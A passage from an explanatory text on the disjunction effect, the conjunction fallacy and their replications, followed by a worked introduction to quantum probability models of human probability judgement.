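In their other well-known example, the vacation problem, students imagine that they have just taken a hard exam and see a cheap holiday in Hawaii, on offer for one day only. They can buy it, decline it, or pay $5 to keep the offer open until they have their results. Most students who imagined that they had passed chose to buy the holiday, and so did most who imagined that they had failed. Most who imagined not knowing their result chose to pay the $5. On the reason-based account, the holiday is a reward after a pass and a consolation after a fail, but a student who does not know the result has no clear reason to go.

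Paying to wait is a mistake for a student who would buy the vacation in either case, because the information cannot change the decision, but it makes sense for a student who would go only to celebrate or only to recover. The vacation problem therefore shows that people will pay for the missing information, but the group figures don't show how many of them would have bought the vacation either way.

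For the gamble, Tversky and Shafir also gave a calculation based on prospect theory, with its reference point and a heavier weight on losses than on gains. Suppose a gain of x dollars has a value of √x and a loss of x dollars a value of −2√x. These functions are only illustrative, but they show the mechanism:

| First round | Value of stopping | Value of playing again |
|---|---|---|
| Won $200 | √200 = 14.1 | 0.5 × √400 + 0.5 × √100 = 15.0 |
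| Lost $100 | −2√100 = −20.0 | 0.5 × √100 − 0.5 × 2√200 = −9.1 |
| Unknown | 0 | 0.5 × √200 − 0.5 × 2√100 = −2.9 |

When people know the result of the first gamble, they add the second gamble to what they have already won or lost, and playing is the better choice in either case. When they don't know the result, they judge the second gamble by itself, starting from zero, and the possible loss puts them off. The violation comes from this change of reference point, while probabilities enter the calculation in the ordinary way.

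### Defecting against a known move

The prisoner's dilemma, in which neither player normally sees the other's choice, gave a second test. Pothos and Busemeyer (2009), in *A quantum probability explanation for violations of 'rational' decision theory*, use these payoffs as an example:

| | Other defects | Other cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| You defect | 10 each | You 25, other 5 |
| You cooperate | You 5, other 25 | 20 each |

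Defecting earns a player 5 more whatever the other player does: 25 instead of 20 if the other cooperates, and 10 instead of 5 if the other defects. Yet both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. By the sure-thing principle, a player who would defect against either known move should also defect when the move is unknown.

*Thinking through uncertainty* (Shafir and Tversky, 1992) found that many players violated the sure-thing principle in the prisoner's dilemma. The defection rate was 97% when players knew that the other had defected, 84% when they knew that the other had cooperated, and 63% when they did not know. The inequality from Gelastopoulos and Le Mens implies that if everyone obeyed the principle, at least 97 + 84 − 100 = 81% would have defected when the other's move was unknown. The actual figure is 18 points lower, so the group averages are incompatible with the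 principle here, although they are compatible with it in the gamble.

The reason-based account of the gambles also applies to the prisoner's dilemma. A player who knows the other has cooperated defects to get the highest payoff. A player who knows the other has defected does so to avoid the lowest payoff, and perhaps to punish the other player. When the other's move is unknown, neither reason is apparent. The player also has to consider the whole payoff table instead of one column, which makes the advantage of mutual cooperation (20 each) over mutual defection (10 each) more noticeable.

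Shafir and Tversky added an account based on wishful thinking, which Pothos and Busemeyer connect with cognitive dissonance, the tendency to bring beliefs into line with actions. Players who lean towards cooperating come to expect that the other will cooperate too. That expectation alone is no reason to cooperate, because defecting against a cooperator still pays 25 instead of 20. Players must also act as if their own choice made the same choice by the other more likely. Let q be the probability that the other player's move matches theirs. With the payoffs above,

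cooperating is worth 20q + 5(1 − q) = 5 + 15q

defecting is worth 10q + 25(1 − q) = 25 − 15q

and cooperating is better when q is above 2/3. Once the other's move is known, there is nothing left to influence, so the attraction of cooperating disappears. Shafir and Tversky called this "quasi-magical thinking" because the players know that their choice has no such effect. Someone who sincerely believed that it did would not be violating the sure-thing principle, which covers only choices that leave the uncertain event unaffected.

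### Repeating the prisoner's dilemma

Later experimenters have mostly found the lowest defection rate when the other player's move is unknown, but the size of the drop varies widely. Li and Taplin (2002) ran seven experiments. Pothos and Busemeyer summarise the defection rates as 83% against a known defector, 66% against a known cooperator and 60% against an unknown move. Moreira and Wichert (2016), in *Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making*, average all seven experiments and give 82%, 77% and 72%, in the same order. In both summaries, the rate for an unknown move is only 5 or 6 points below the rate for a known cooperator. Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang (2006) found a larger gap, with rates of 91%, 84% and 66%.

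In *Testing Two Explanations for the Disjunction Effect in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, Hristova and Grinberg (2010) investigated what causes the drop. Their 33 participants played 80 games against a computer, including 18 prisoner's dilemmas used in the analysis. Half of these had awkward payoffs, such as 106, 94, 41 and 32, and half had round ones, such as 100, 90, 40 and 30. If people cooperate because the full table is hard to think through, round numbers should reduce the effect. In a second experiment, they told 27 people that the computer had fixed all its moves before the session, which should discourage quasi-magical thinking.

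The table below gives defection rates, with the lowest rate in the unknown condition that the sure-thing principle would allow.

| Experiment | Other defects | Other cooperates | Unknown | Lowest allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafir and Tversky | 97% | 84% | 63% | 81% |
| Li and Taplin, as given by Pothos and Busemeyer | 83% | 66% | 60% | 49% |
| Busemeyer, Matthew and Wang | 91% | 84% | 66% | 75% |
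| Hristova and Grinberg, awkward payoffs | 88% | 89% | 73% | 77% |
| Same, round payoffs | 94% | 84% | 80% | 78% |
| Moves fixed in advance, awkward payoffs | 93% | 88% | 79% | 81% |
| Moves fixed in advance, round payoffs | 90% | 84% | 86% | 74% |

In the first experiment, awkward payoffs produced a clear disjunction effect. With round payoffs, the condition in which the computer's move was unknown no longer differed significantly from the condition in which it had cooperated. Eye-tracking confirmed that round numbers were easier: players looked at their own possible payoffs for an average of 1.88 seconds, compared with 2.27 seconds for awkward ones. Telling people that the moves were already fixed weakened the effect further, and eliminated it when the payoffs were round.

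Both explanations have some support, but the samples are small, and a significant effect in one condition and a non-significant one in another do not show that the two conditions differ. With awkward payoffs and fixed moves, players still defected 9 percentage points less often when the other player's move was unknown than when they knew the other player had cooperated.

In *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games* (1999), instead of revealing the other player's move, Croson asked some participants to guess it before choosing their own. In two versions of the dilemma, the defection rate averaged 67% among those who guessed that the other would defect, 32% among those who guessed cooperation, and 30% among those who were not asked to guess. The last two figures are almost equal, so it is fairer to compare the participants who were not asked to guess with everyone who guessed.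 The overall rate for those who guessed depends on how their guesses divided, but an even split would make it 49.5%, almost 20 points above the rate without a guess.

The objection based on revealed results does not apply to this design, although asking for a guess may itself change how a person thinks. The inequality does not apply either, because participants sorted themselves into the two guessing groups. Croson also found the effect in a game that was not a dilemma, where a wish for mutual cooperation is a less likely explanation. She took this as support for reason-based choice, but Hristova and Grinberg reply that such games are a poor test of the effect of complexity in a real dilemma.

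### Repeating the gamble

The disjunction effect in the two-stage gamble has replicated much less well. Kühberger, Komunska and Perner (2001) ran four versions and found no significant effect in any of them. Two versions used a separate group for each condition, one with the original stakes converted into Austrian schillings and the other with lower stakes. A third gave all three conditions to the same 35 people. In a fourth, with real money, they led students to believe that they were gambling with their own cash and cancelled the debts afterwards.

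Lambdin and Burdsal (2007) argued that comparing separate groups cannot test the sure-thing principle, and that the relevant people are those who would play after either a win or a loss. They gave 55 people all three conditions (win, loss and unknown result) in random order. Fewer people played when the result was unknown than after a win or a loss, and 9 of the 21 who would play after either result refused when it was unknown.

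Ziano, Kong and colleagues (2020), in *Replication*, repeated both of the 1992 problems with 890 people online, randomly assigning each person to answer either one condition or all of them. They measured how strongly choices depended on the condition using Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no dependence) to 1. For the vacation problem, V was 0.30, compared with 0.22 in the original. For the gamble, it was 0.11, with a confidence interval that included zero, compared with 0.26 in the original. The results were very similar whether people answered one condition or all of them. The vacation problem is therefore the more repeatable of the two, though many people may have had a sound reason to wait in that problem.

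Broekaert and his co-authors varied the stakes from a $50 win or $25 loss to a $400 win or $200 loss. In their first experiment, 94 people answered every condition in random order and showed no disjunction effect at any stake. Two other groups, of 118 and 114 people, faced only known or only unknown results. At the lowest stakes, people in these groups played *more* often when the result was unknown, 87% against 68% after a win and 71% after a loss, although the difference was not significant after correcting for the five stakes tested.

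Their second experiment was much larger, with 822 people who passed the attention checks. About half answered the questions with known results first, and the rest started with the questions where the result was unknown. The next table compares the experiments in which the same people responded under all three conditions. The figures from Broekaert and his co-authors are for the original stakes of $200 and $100. The last column shows how many of the people who would play after either known result refused when the result was unknown.

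| Experiment | People | After a win | After a loss | Unknown | Refused when unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Shafir | 98 | 69% | 59% | 36% | 65% |
| Kühberger, Komunska and Perner | 35 | 80% | 37% | 43% | 23% |
| Lambdin and Burdsal | 55 | 64% | 47% | 38% | 43% |
| Broekaert and colleagues, random order | 94 | 45% | 66% | 60% | 18% |
| Same, known results first | 407 | 60% | 73% | 67% | 18% |
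| Same, unknown results first | 415 | 58% | 65% | 70% | 17% |

The original experiment and Lambdin and Burdsal's are the only ones in which people played less often when the outcome was unknown than after either a known win or a known loss. In the largest experiment, people who saw the known outcomes first played in the unknown condition at roughly the rate given by the law of total probability, which is a weighted average of the rates after a win and after a loss. Those who saw the unknown outcomes first played more often when the outcome was unknown, the reverse of the 1992 finding. In all three newer samples, people were more willing to play after a loss than after a win, whereas earlier studies had found the opposite.

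The researchers then divided the participants by their attitude to risk, using ten single gambles that everyone had also faced with no earlier round. The 393 people who accepted all ten showed neither a reliable disjunction effect nor its reverse. Among the 429 more cautious people, the direction of the result depended on the order of the questions. Those who began with the unknown results played significantly more often when they did not know the result than when they did. Those who began with the known results played slightly less often when they did not know, but the evidence is borderline (p = 0.045, or 0.062 after correcting for tied scores).

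The prospect theory calculation has difficulty explaining these findings. Multiplying all the amounts by the same factor increases the advantage of playing after a known result, so larger stakes should make people more willing to play, but participants became less willing. The calculation also does not explain why the order of the questions should turn a deficit into an excess.

Differences in design may explain some of the disagreement between experiments. Tversky and Shafir spread the three versions over two and a half weeks, while Kühberger and Lambdin and their co-authors presented them together. Answering all three in one sitting can show people what they would do under each result, which, by Tversky and Shafir's account, should remove the effect. People may also try to keep their answers consistent, or carry over a mood or habit from one question to the next.

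But Kühberger and his colleagues found no disjunction effect with separate groups either, and Ziano and his colleagues found much the same results in both designs. The order effect is even harder to reconcile with the reason-based account. On that account, seeing the known results first should have made people aware of their preferences and protected them from the disjunction effect. Yet in the largest experiment, the only trace of the effect came from people who had seen the known results first.

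## Errors in judging "and" and "or" statements

The conjunction and disjunction fallacies conflict with classical probability more directly than the disjunction effect does, if people understand the question as the experimenter meant it.

### The Linda problem

The standard example comes from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983). In it, 142 undergraduates read that Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and that she studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They then judged which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most (85%) picked the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

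Statistical training made little difference when the comparison was easy to overlook. When people ranked eight statements, 89% of students with no background in statistics placed the feminist bank teller above the bank teller, as did 85% of doctoral students who had taken advanced courses in probability and decision theory. Training helped more when people rated only those two statements. In that version, 36% of graduate students with several statistics courses made the error, compared with 82% of undergraduates.

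Physicians made the same error in their own field. When they ranked the possible symptoms of a patient with a blood clot in the lungs, most ranked the combination of shortness of breath and partial paralysis as more likely than partial paralysis. Across five such problems, the error rate averaged 91%.

The Linda story also produces the disjunction fallacy. Busemeyer and colleagues draw on a 1984 experiment by Morier and Borgida, who obtained these average judgements from 64 responses each:

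| Statement about Linda | Average judged probability |
|---|---|
| Feminist | 0.83 |
| Feminist or bank teller | 0.60 |
| Feminist and bank teller | 0.36 |
| Bank teller | 0.26 |

The average rating for "feminist and bank teller" (0.36) is 0.10 higher than for "bank teller" (0.26), and the average for "feminist or bank teller" (0.60) is 0.23 lower than for "feminist" (0.83). Group figures could hide what individuals did in the two-stage gamble, but these averages show that at least some people rated "feminist and bank teller" above "bank teller". If nobody had, its average could not be higher. The four averages also violate the addition formula, which gives 0.83 + 0.26 − 0.36 = 0.73 for "feminist or bank teller", not 0.60.

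People make a related error even when the statements contain no "or". *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos, 2018) cites an experiment in which people looked at a photograph of an Alpine scene and judged it more likely to come from Switzerland than from Europe.

### Whether people misread the question

Some of these answers could be sensible if people understood the question differently than intended. When "bank teller" appears next to "bank teller and feminist", it may suggest a bank teller who is not a feminist. "And" sometimes means "or", as when a book is for "parents and teachers", and "probable" can mean something closer to "believable".

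Tversky and Kahneman tested the first possibility by changing the plain statement to say that Linda works as a bank teller "whether or not" she is an active feminist. With this wording, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely, down from 82% with the original wording. Misreading may therefore explain part of the effect, but most people still made the error. The researchers also asked 62 of the physicians whether they had taken each symptom to be the patient's only one, and 60 said they had not.

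Asking people to bet avoids the word "probable". When people could win $10 if their chosen statement about Linda was true, 56% bet that she was a feminist bank teller. In another problem, people imagined or watched 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, and could win $25 if a sequence they chose appeared. The main options were RGRRR and GRGRRR. The second is the first with an extra green in front, so it cannot appear unless the first does. The chance of the first starting at any given roll is 2/3 × (1/3)⁴ = 0.0082, compared with 0.0055 for the second. Yet 65% of those playing for real money chose the second, whose share of greens is closer to the die's.

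In *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy* (2002), Sides, Osherson and colleagues asked participants to bet on statements that were clearly conjunctions. Participants preferred to bet that the cigarette tax would rise and teenage smoking would fall, rather than just that teenage smoking would fall. Errors were as frequent with bets as with ordinary questions about probability. In *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, Bonini, Tentori and Osherson designed bets to discourage people from reading the single statement as "this and not the other", and still found frequent errors.

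The tax bets also count against the explanation that people reverse the conditional probability, judging how likely Linda's description would be if she were a feminist bank teller. That probability can be higher than the probability of the description if she were a bank teller, without breaking any rule. Busemeyer and colleagues point out that this reversal cannot explain a preference between bets on the future, because today's tax and smoking rates are equally certain whichever bet wins.

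### Frequencies, payment and discussion

The main evidence on the other side is that people make this error less often when asked for a number of people instead of a percentage or probability. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five percent gave the second group the higher figure. When students were asked how many of 100 men were in each group, only 25% did. In a 1988 study by Klaus Fiedler, the error rate fell from more than 80% for probabilities to about 20% for frequencies.

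Busemeyer and colleagues reply that early comparisons of this kind also switched people from ranking statements to rating them, and that later studies found little or no difference between probability and frequency ratings. This reply does not apply to the health survey, where both versions asked for numerical estimates.

The largest recent test, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), repeated a 2001 experiment that Kahneman had designed with a critic, Ralph Hertwig. All 1,032 participants read about Linda and about James, a rebellious man from a Bohemian family, and each estimated how many of 100 such people fitted one description. Hertwig had argued that people might read "bank tellers and feminists" as covering both groups combined, so some participants saw "bank tellers and are feminists" instead.

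| Average estimate, out of 100 | Linda | James |
|---|---|---|
| Likely group (feminists; artists) | 58.4 | 36.2 |
| Unlikely group (bank tellers; Republicans) | 9.9 | 18.4 |
| Both, joined by "and" | 18.8 | 15.2 |
| Both, joined by "and are" | 19.6 | 15.6 |

For Linda, participants assigned about twice as many people to the combined description as to "bank tellers". This difference could have arisen if roughly one participant in six had taken "and" to mean everyone in either group, but the wording "and are" is much harder to read that way and gave almost the same average. There was no conjunction error for James. The researchers call this a likely failed replication, since the original experiments had found the effect for him with at least one wording.

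Each person in this experiment estimated either the single group or the combined one, so no one could notice a conflict. In the health survey, people estimated both, and they made fewer errors when counting out of 100. Frequencies therefore seem to help people see that one group contains the other, but they don't seem to remove the impression that leads to the error.

Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, gave the two-option Linda problem to 361 students and found lower error rates:

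| | Alone | In pairs | In threes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment for the answer | 58% | 48% | 26% |
| $4 for the correct answer | 33% | 13% | 10% |

They concluded that the fallacy is of no serious concern for economics. However, the payment condition added an incentive and also told students that a correct answer existed. Discussion helped less than it would have if anyone who saw the answer could convince the others. A group of three would then fail only when all three members would have failed alone. Without payment, this would happen about 0.58³ = 20% of the time, compared with the observed 26%.

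Small changes in the story also affect the error rate. When Charness and colleagues deleted the word "single" from Linda's description, the error rate for unpaid students working alone fell from 58% to 36%. Tversky and Kahneman warned that they had constructed their problems to produce errors, so their rates do not show how common the fallacy is in everyday judgement.

### What makes the errors larger or smaller

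Both fallacies are largest when one event seems likely and the other unlikely. Busemeyer and colleagues collected the averages below from a 1991 study of "and" statements by Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen and a 2002 study of "or" statements by Fisk. The two studies used different events.

| Pair of events | Each alone (1991) | "And" | Each alone (2002) | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both unlikely | 0.28, 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.36, 0.14 | 0.27 |
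| One of each | 0.77, 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.73, 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Both likely | 0.76, 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.80, 0.62 | 0.75 |

The average judgment for "and" statements breaks the rule only in the mixed pair, while the average for "or" statements breaks it in all three pairs. This pattern may help explain the result for James, since participants' judgments of artists and Republicans differed by only 18 points, compared with 49 for feminists and bank tellers.

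The order of the questions also matters. In a 2003 experiment by Stolarz-Fantino and colleagues, 105 people rated the unlikely event before the conjunction. Their ratings averaged 0.14 for the event and 0.17 for the conjunction, a difference that was not significant. Another 102 people rated the conjunction first, and their ratings averaged 0.18 for the event and 0.26 for the conjunction, which was a significant error. Most of the change was in the conjunction rating, so people who have already rated the unlikely event may use that rating as a guide when they judge the conjunction.

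But rating the unlikely event first does not always prevent the error. In the health survey, people estimated the share of men with heart attacks before they estimated the conjunction, and 65% still made the error. The error rate fell to 31% when people also estimated the share of men over 55 beforehand.

Unpacking an event, or listing some of the ways it could happen, also changes how likely people judge it to be, although its classical probability stays the same. People rate "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" as more likely than "homicide", but "death from pneumonia or other diseases" as less likely than "death from disease". Tversky and Koehler's support theory (1994) explains the first result, since mentioning the components makes them come to mind more easily, but it cannot explain the second. Sloman and colleagues, who reported the second result in 2004, suggested that an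 unlikely example such as pneumonia draws people's attention away from more typical causes.

Conjunction errors become much rarer when the two events exclude each other. Students in a study by Tversky and Kahneman read about Bill, an intelligent but unimaginative man. They judged "Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" less likely than either statement alone, although being bored by music fit his description well.

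### Representativeness

Tversky and Kahneman explained the Linda problem by representativeness, which means judging how probable something is by how closely it matches a typical case. Adding a detail can improve the match even though it can never raise the probability. When 88 other students ranked the statements by how well Linda resembled a typical member of each group, 85% put feminists first, feminist bank tellers next and bank tellers last. The average rankings for resemblance and for probability were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. When the researchers described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule. Representativeness can also explain the photograph result, since an Alpine scene is more typical of Switzerland than of Europe.

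"Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning" (1983) also proposed a second mechanism, in which a causal link between two events makes them seem more likely together than one of them alone. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the statement added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police, 50% ranked it as more likely.

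Representativeness explains these errors less well when the two statements concern different people. "Linda is a feminist and Bill plays jazz" does not describe one person whom Linda or Bill could resemble, yet some studies found almost as many errors with such pairs as with statements about one person. However, in a version of the health survey, the error rate fell from 58% to 29% when the heart attack and the age referred to two unrelated men.

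People also make the error when they have no description to match. In one task, a single player has ten chips, two of them blue, and wins by drawing a blue one. The opposing team has two players, one with an identical set and the other with eight blue chips among ten, and both must draw blue to win. The single player wins with probability 0.20 and the team with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. In a 2005 study by Fisk and Slattery, 29% of adults thought the team more likely to win. They argued that people perceive high chances as representative, but "representative" then means little more than "likely".

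*Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) compared problems about chips with problems about descriptions of people in three preregistered studies. Adults who made more errors on one kind also made more on the other, which suggests a shared cause. Asking adults to think aloud reduced their errors with descriptions but not with chips, so representativeness is unlikely to be the only cause.

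### Averaging

The other early account is that people average the likelihoods of the two parts. An average always lies between the two numbers, so it is too high for "and" and too low for "or". Morier and Borgida's results fit if people give "feminist" a weight of about 0.18 for "and" and 0.60 for "or":

0.18 × 0.83 + 0.82 × 0.26 = 0.36

0.60 × 0.83 + 0.40 × 0.26 = 0.60

Two adjustable weights can always reproduce two averages that lie in this range, so the fit is a weak test of the account. But the account correctly predicts that errors grow with the gap between the two likelihoods, and it can also explain errors involving unrelated people or poker chips. It also fits the finding that adding a moderately likely statement raises the rating of an unlikely one and lowers the rating of a likely one.

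But averaging ignores how the two parts are related. It predicts that people will rate "bored by music and plays jazz" between its two halves, but they rate it below both. It also cannot explain why people sometimes rate a conjunction above both of its parts. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a runner whose best time for the mile was 4:06, and 48% rated the combination of running the second half in under 1:55 and finishing in under 4 minutes as more likely than either event. These double errors are uncommon, and Busemeyer and colleagues suggest that random variation may produce many of them when both events seem very likely.

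Judgements about a college applicant called Joe are stronger evidence against averaging with fixed weights. People thought it more likely that Harvard and Princeton had both accepted him than that Oklahoma had rejected him and Princeton had accepted him. They also thought it more likely that Oklahoma and Texas had both rejected him than that Harvard had accepted him and Texas had rejected him. In a fixed-weight average, the shared statement contributes the same amount to both options, so changing it from Princeton's acceptance to Texas's rejection could not reverse the order. People were evidently judging whether the two decisions made sense together.

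## How quantum probability computes a judgement

In quantum probability, a judgement about two statements can depend on how they relate to each other and which one a person considers first. Averaging the two likelihoods leaves out both factors. The theory represents beliefs as an arrow and answers as lines, planes or larger flat spaces, and the probabilities depend on the angles between them.

The main operation is projection. If an arrow of length one has its tail on a line, its projection onto the line is the segment from the tail to the foot of a perpendicular dropped from the tip. The projection's length is the cosine of the angle between the arrow and the line, so it is 1 when the arrow lies along the line and 0 when the two are at right angles.

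### Five postulates and their classical counterparts

Busemeyer and colleagues base their model of judgement on five postulates, each of which has a classical counterpart:

| | Classical probability | Quantum probability |
|---|---|---|
| A person's beliefs | A probability function: one number for each possibility, adding up to 1 | A state vector: an arrow of length one, with an amplitude along each axis |
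| An answer | A subset of the possibilities | A subspace: a line, plane or larger flat space through the origin |
| Its probability | The sum of the probabilities in the subset | The squared length of the state vector's projection onto the subspace |
| Accepting an answer as true | Conditional probability: drop the other possibilities and rescale the rest to add up to 1 | Lüders' rule: project the state vector onto the subspace and rescale it to length one |
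| Two questions | Always share one set of possibilities | Compatible if they share one set of axes, incompatible if they do not |

Suppose that asking whether Linda is a feminist brings three features to mind: feminist or not, young or old, gay or straight. These make eight combinations, which classical theory treats as possibilities and quantum theory treats as perpendicular axes. The rules are the same as in two dimensions. The answer "feminist" covers four of the combinations, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities in classical theory, or of their squared amplitudes in quantum theory. The projector for "feminist" keeps those four amplitudes and sets the others to zero.

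Squaring makes the probabilities add up to 1. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of an arrow's components along perpendicular axes add up to the square of its length, which is 1. Physicists call this way of calculating probabilities Born's rule. *Can quantum probability provide a new direction for cognitive modeling?* cites the mathematician Andrew Gleason's theorem that, in three or more dimensions, any consistent way of assigning probabilities to subspaces must come from a state vector by this rule, or from a weighted mixture of state vectors.

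The subspaces for mutually exclusive answers are at right angles to each other. If someone is certain that Linda is a feminist, their state vector lies in the "feminist" subspace, so its projection onto the "not a feminist" subspace has length zero.

Psychologically, the squared length measures how well an answer fits what a person believes. Busemeyer and colleagues see this as a precise version of representativeness, and compare it to the share of variation that a regression accounts for. In an earlier version of their work, they also describe a question as a memory cue and the projection as a measure of how closely the cue matches what the person has in mind.

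So far the two theories differ only in notation, because the quantum model represents probabilities by their square roots, which are then squared to get the probabilities back. The theories can give different probabilities when two questions use different axes.

### Linda in two dimensions

The smallest example is two-dimensional. The state vector, which represents a person's beliefs after reading about Linda, points at 0°. The "feminist" axis is at 30° and the "bank teller" axis is at 80°. The opposite answers are at right angles to these, so "not a feminist" is at 120° and "not a bank teller" is at 170°. The angles are invented, but the layout resembles the diagram for the same problem in Pothos and Busemeyer's *Quantum Cognition* (2022). The story makes "feminist" likely and "bank teller" unlikely, while being a feminist neither suggests nor rules out being a bank teller.

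The single judgements take one projection each:

P(feminist) = cos² 30° = 0.866² = 0.75

P(bank teller) = cos² 80° = 0.174² = 0.03

No line in the plane stands for "feminist and bank teller", because the two axes meet only at the origin. The model therefore takes the questions one at a time. If the person first accepts that Linda is a feminist, the projection has length 0.866 and lies along the 30° axis. Lüders' rule stretches it back to length one, so the new state vector points at 30°. From there, the "bank teller" axis is only 50° away:

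P(bank teller given feminist) = cos² 50° = 0.643² = 0.41

P(feminist, then bank teller) = 0.75 × 0.41 = 0.31

In the other order, the person first accepts that Linda is a bank teller, and the state vector moves to 80°:

P(feminist given bank teller) = cos² 50° = 0.41

P(bank teller, then feminist) = 0.03 × 0.41 = 0.012

The model makes "feminist and bank teller" about ten times as probable as "bank teller" alone if people consider feminism first, but less probable than "bank teller" alone if they consider the job first. It therefore produces the conjunction error only in the first order, and it needs a further rule, outside the five postulates, to determine which question people consider first.

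Busemeyer and colleagues interpret first accepting that Linda is a feminist as a form of abstraction. The Linda of the story is hard to imagine working in a bank, but this step discards some of the story's details, and feminists in general are easier to imagine doing all sorts of jobs. Their own numerical example, in three dimensions, is more extreme. The unlikely answer is at right angles to the state vector, so it has probability exactly 0 when the question is asked directly. The likely answer has probability 0.48, and the unlikely answer has probability 0.50 after it, so the sequence has probability 0.24. In classical probability, monotonicity prevents a conjunction from being more probable than either of its parts.

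The two conditional probabilities in the plane are equal because the angle between two lines is the same in both directions. This equality, called reciprocity, holds whenever each answer is a single line. Classical probability does not require it, as the example of windy and rainy days showed. Quantum models can avoid reciprocity by representing answers as planes or larger subspaces.

*Conditions for Quantum Interference in Cognitive Sciences* (2013) denies that Lüders' rule is an extension of classical conditional probability. The paper treats the probability of one answer followed by another as a transition probability rather than a joint probability. The two rules give the same numbers for compatible questions, but the distinction matters for the Linda problem. The 0.31 is the probability of accepting one answer and then the other. The experimenters asked about "feminist *and* bank teller",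 so the model has to assume that people treat "and" as "and then".

### Where the classical sum fails

The law of total probability would make P(bank teller) the sum of two parts, one for feminists and one for everyone else. The first part is 0.31. For the second, the person starts by accepting that Linda is not a feminist, which has probability cos² 120° = 0.25. The "bank teller" axis is 40° from there, so

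P(not a feminist, then bank teller) = 0.25 × cos² 40° = 0.25 × 0.587 = 0.147

The two parts add up to 0.457, but P(bank teller) is 0.030. The difference, −0.43, is the interference term.

It arises because the direct judgement adds amplitudes before squaring. The state vector is the sum of a "feminist" part of length 0.866 and a "not a feminist" part of length 0.5. Projected onto the "bank teller" axis, the first part reaches 0.557 in one direction and the second reaches 0.383 in the opposite direction. They partly cancel:

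P(bank teller) = (0.557 − 0.383)² = 0.310 + 0.147 − 0.427 = 0.030

This cancellation has no classical equivalent, because neither part of the classical sum can reduce the total. The logic also differs. In classical theory, "bank teller" means the same as "feminist bank teller or non-feminist bank teller". This equivalence fails in the plane, where the "bank teller" line meets the "feminist" and "not a feminist" lines only at the origin. Combining the two overlaps therefore gives only the origin, not the whole "bank teller" line.

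The answer "not a bank teller" has an interference term of the same size with the opposite sign, +0.43. Busemeyer and colleagues prove that the two terms always cancel, so the probabilities of "yes" and "no" still add up to 1.

The interference term represents the effect of asking about feminism first. If the job question is asked directly, the chance of "yes" is 3%. If the feminism question comes first, the chance of "yes" to the job question, averaged over both answers about feminism, is 46%. If the person already had a definite view about feminism, with a 75% chance that it was "yes", the chance of "yes" to the job question would be 46% in either case. In the quantum model, the person has no definite view until asked. Pothos and Busemeyer call this state a superposition and distinguish it from ordinary uncertainty, in which a definite view exists but an observer does not know it.

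The name "interference" comes from physics. When light can reach a detector by two paths, the detector can register it less often if nothing records which path it took than if something does. In *Theoretical and empirical reasons for considering the application of quantum probability theory*, Busemeyer and Trueblood compare this to the two-stage gamble, with a win and a loss as the two paths.

A plane is too small for much real data. Morier and Borgida's participants gave "feminist" an average of 0.83 and "feminist and bank teller" 0.36. If 0.36 is the probability of the sequence, the two axes must be about 49° apart. "Bank teller" alone then has a probability of either 0.08 or 0.83, depending on which side of the "feminist" axis it lies, but the observed average was 0.26. Models of real data therefore use more dimensions, or complex numbers as amplitudes. The general formula is

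P(B) = p₁ + p₂ + 2√(p₁p₂) cos θ

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of reaching B by the two routes, and θ is the angle between their contributions. In the plane, the contributions lie on the same line, so cos θ is either 1 or −1. Complex amplitudes allow any value in between. For Morier and Borgida's averages, p₁ is 0.36 and p₂ is 0.17 × 0.57 = 0.10, and cos θ = −0.53 gives exactly 0.26.

Choosing θ to match one number does not by itself explain that number. *A model of quantum-like decision-making with applications to psychology and cognitive science* (2007) points out that any violation of the law of total probability can be written as an interference term, whether or not it has anything to do with quantum physics. Some violations need a version of the formula without a cosine. *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* warns that quantum models add parameters that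 researchers can fit to the data without explaining them. Support for the models has to come from predictions that hold for any value of θ, or from reasons to expect a particular value.

### Compatible questions bring back the classical rules

Suppose instead that a person has formed beliefs about all four combinations of feminist or not and bank teller or not. The model then needs four perpendicular axes. With made-up numbers, the amplitudes might be:

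| Combination | Amplitude | Squared amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| Feminist, bank teller | 0.141 | 0.02 |
| Feminist, other job | 0.854 | 0.73 |
| Not a feminist, bank teller | 0.100 | 0.01 |
| Not a feminist, other job | 0.490 | 0.24 |

Projecting onto "feminist" keeps the first two amplitudes, and projecting the result onto "bank teller" keeps only the first. The reverse order also leaves only the first, so the conjunction has probability 0.02 either way. Projecting onto "bank teller" alone keeps the first and third amplitudes. These lie along perpendicular axes, so they cannot cancel, and by Pythagoras's theorem the probability of "bank teller" is the sum of their squares, 0.03. The interference term is zero, and there is no conjunction error because the conjunction is less probable than "bank teller" alone.

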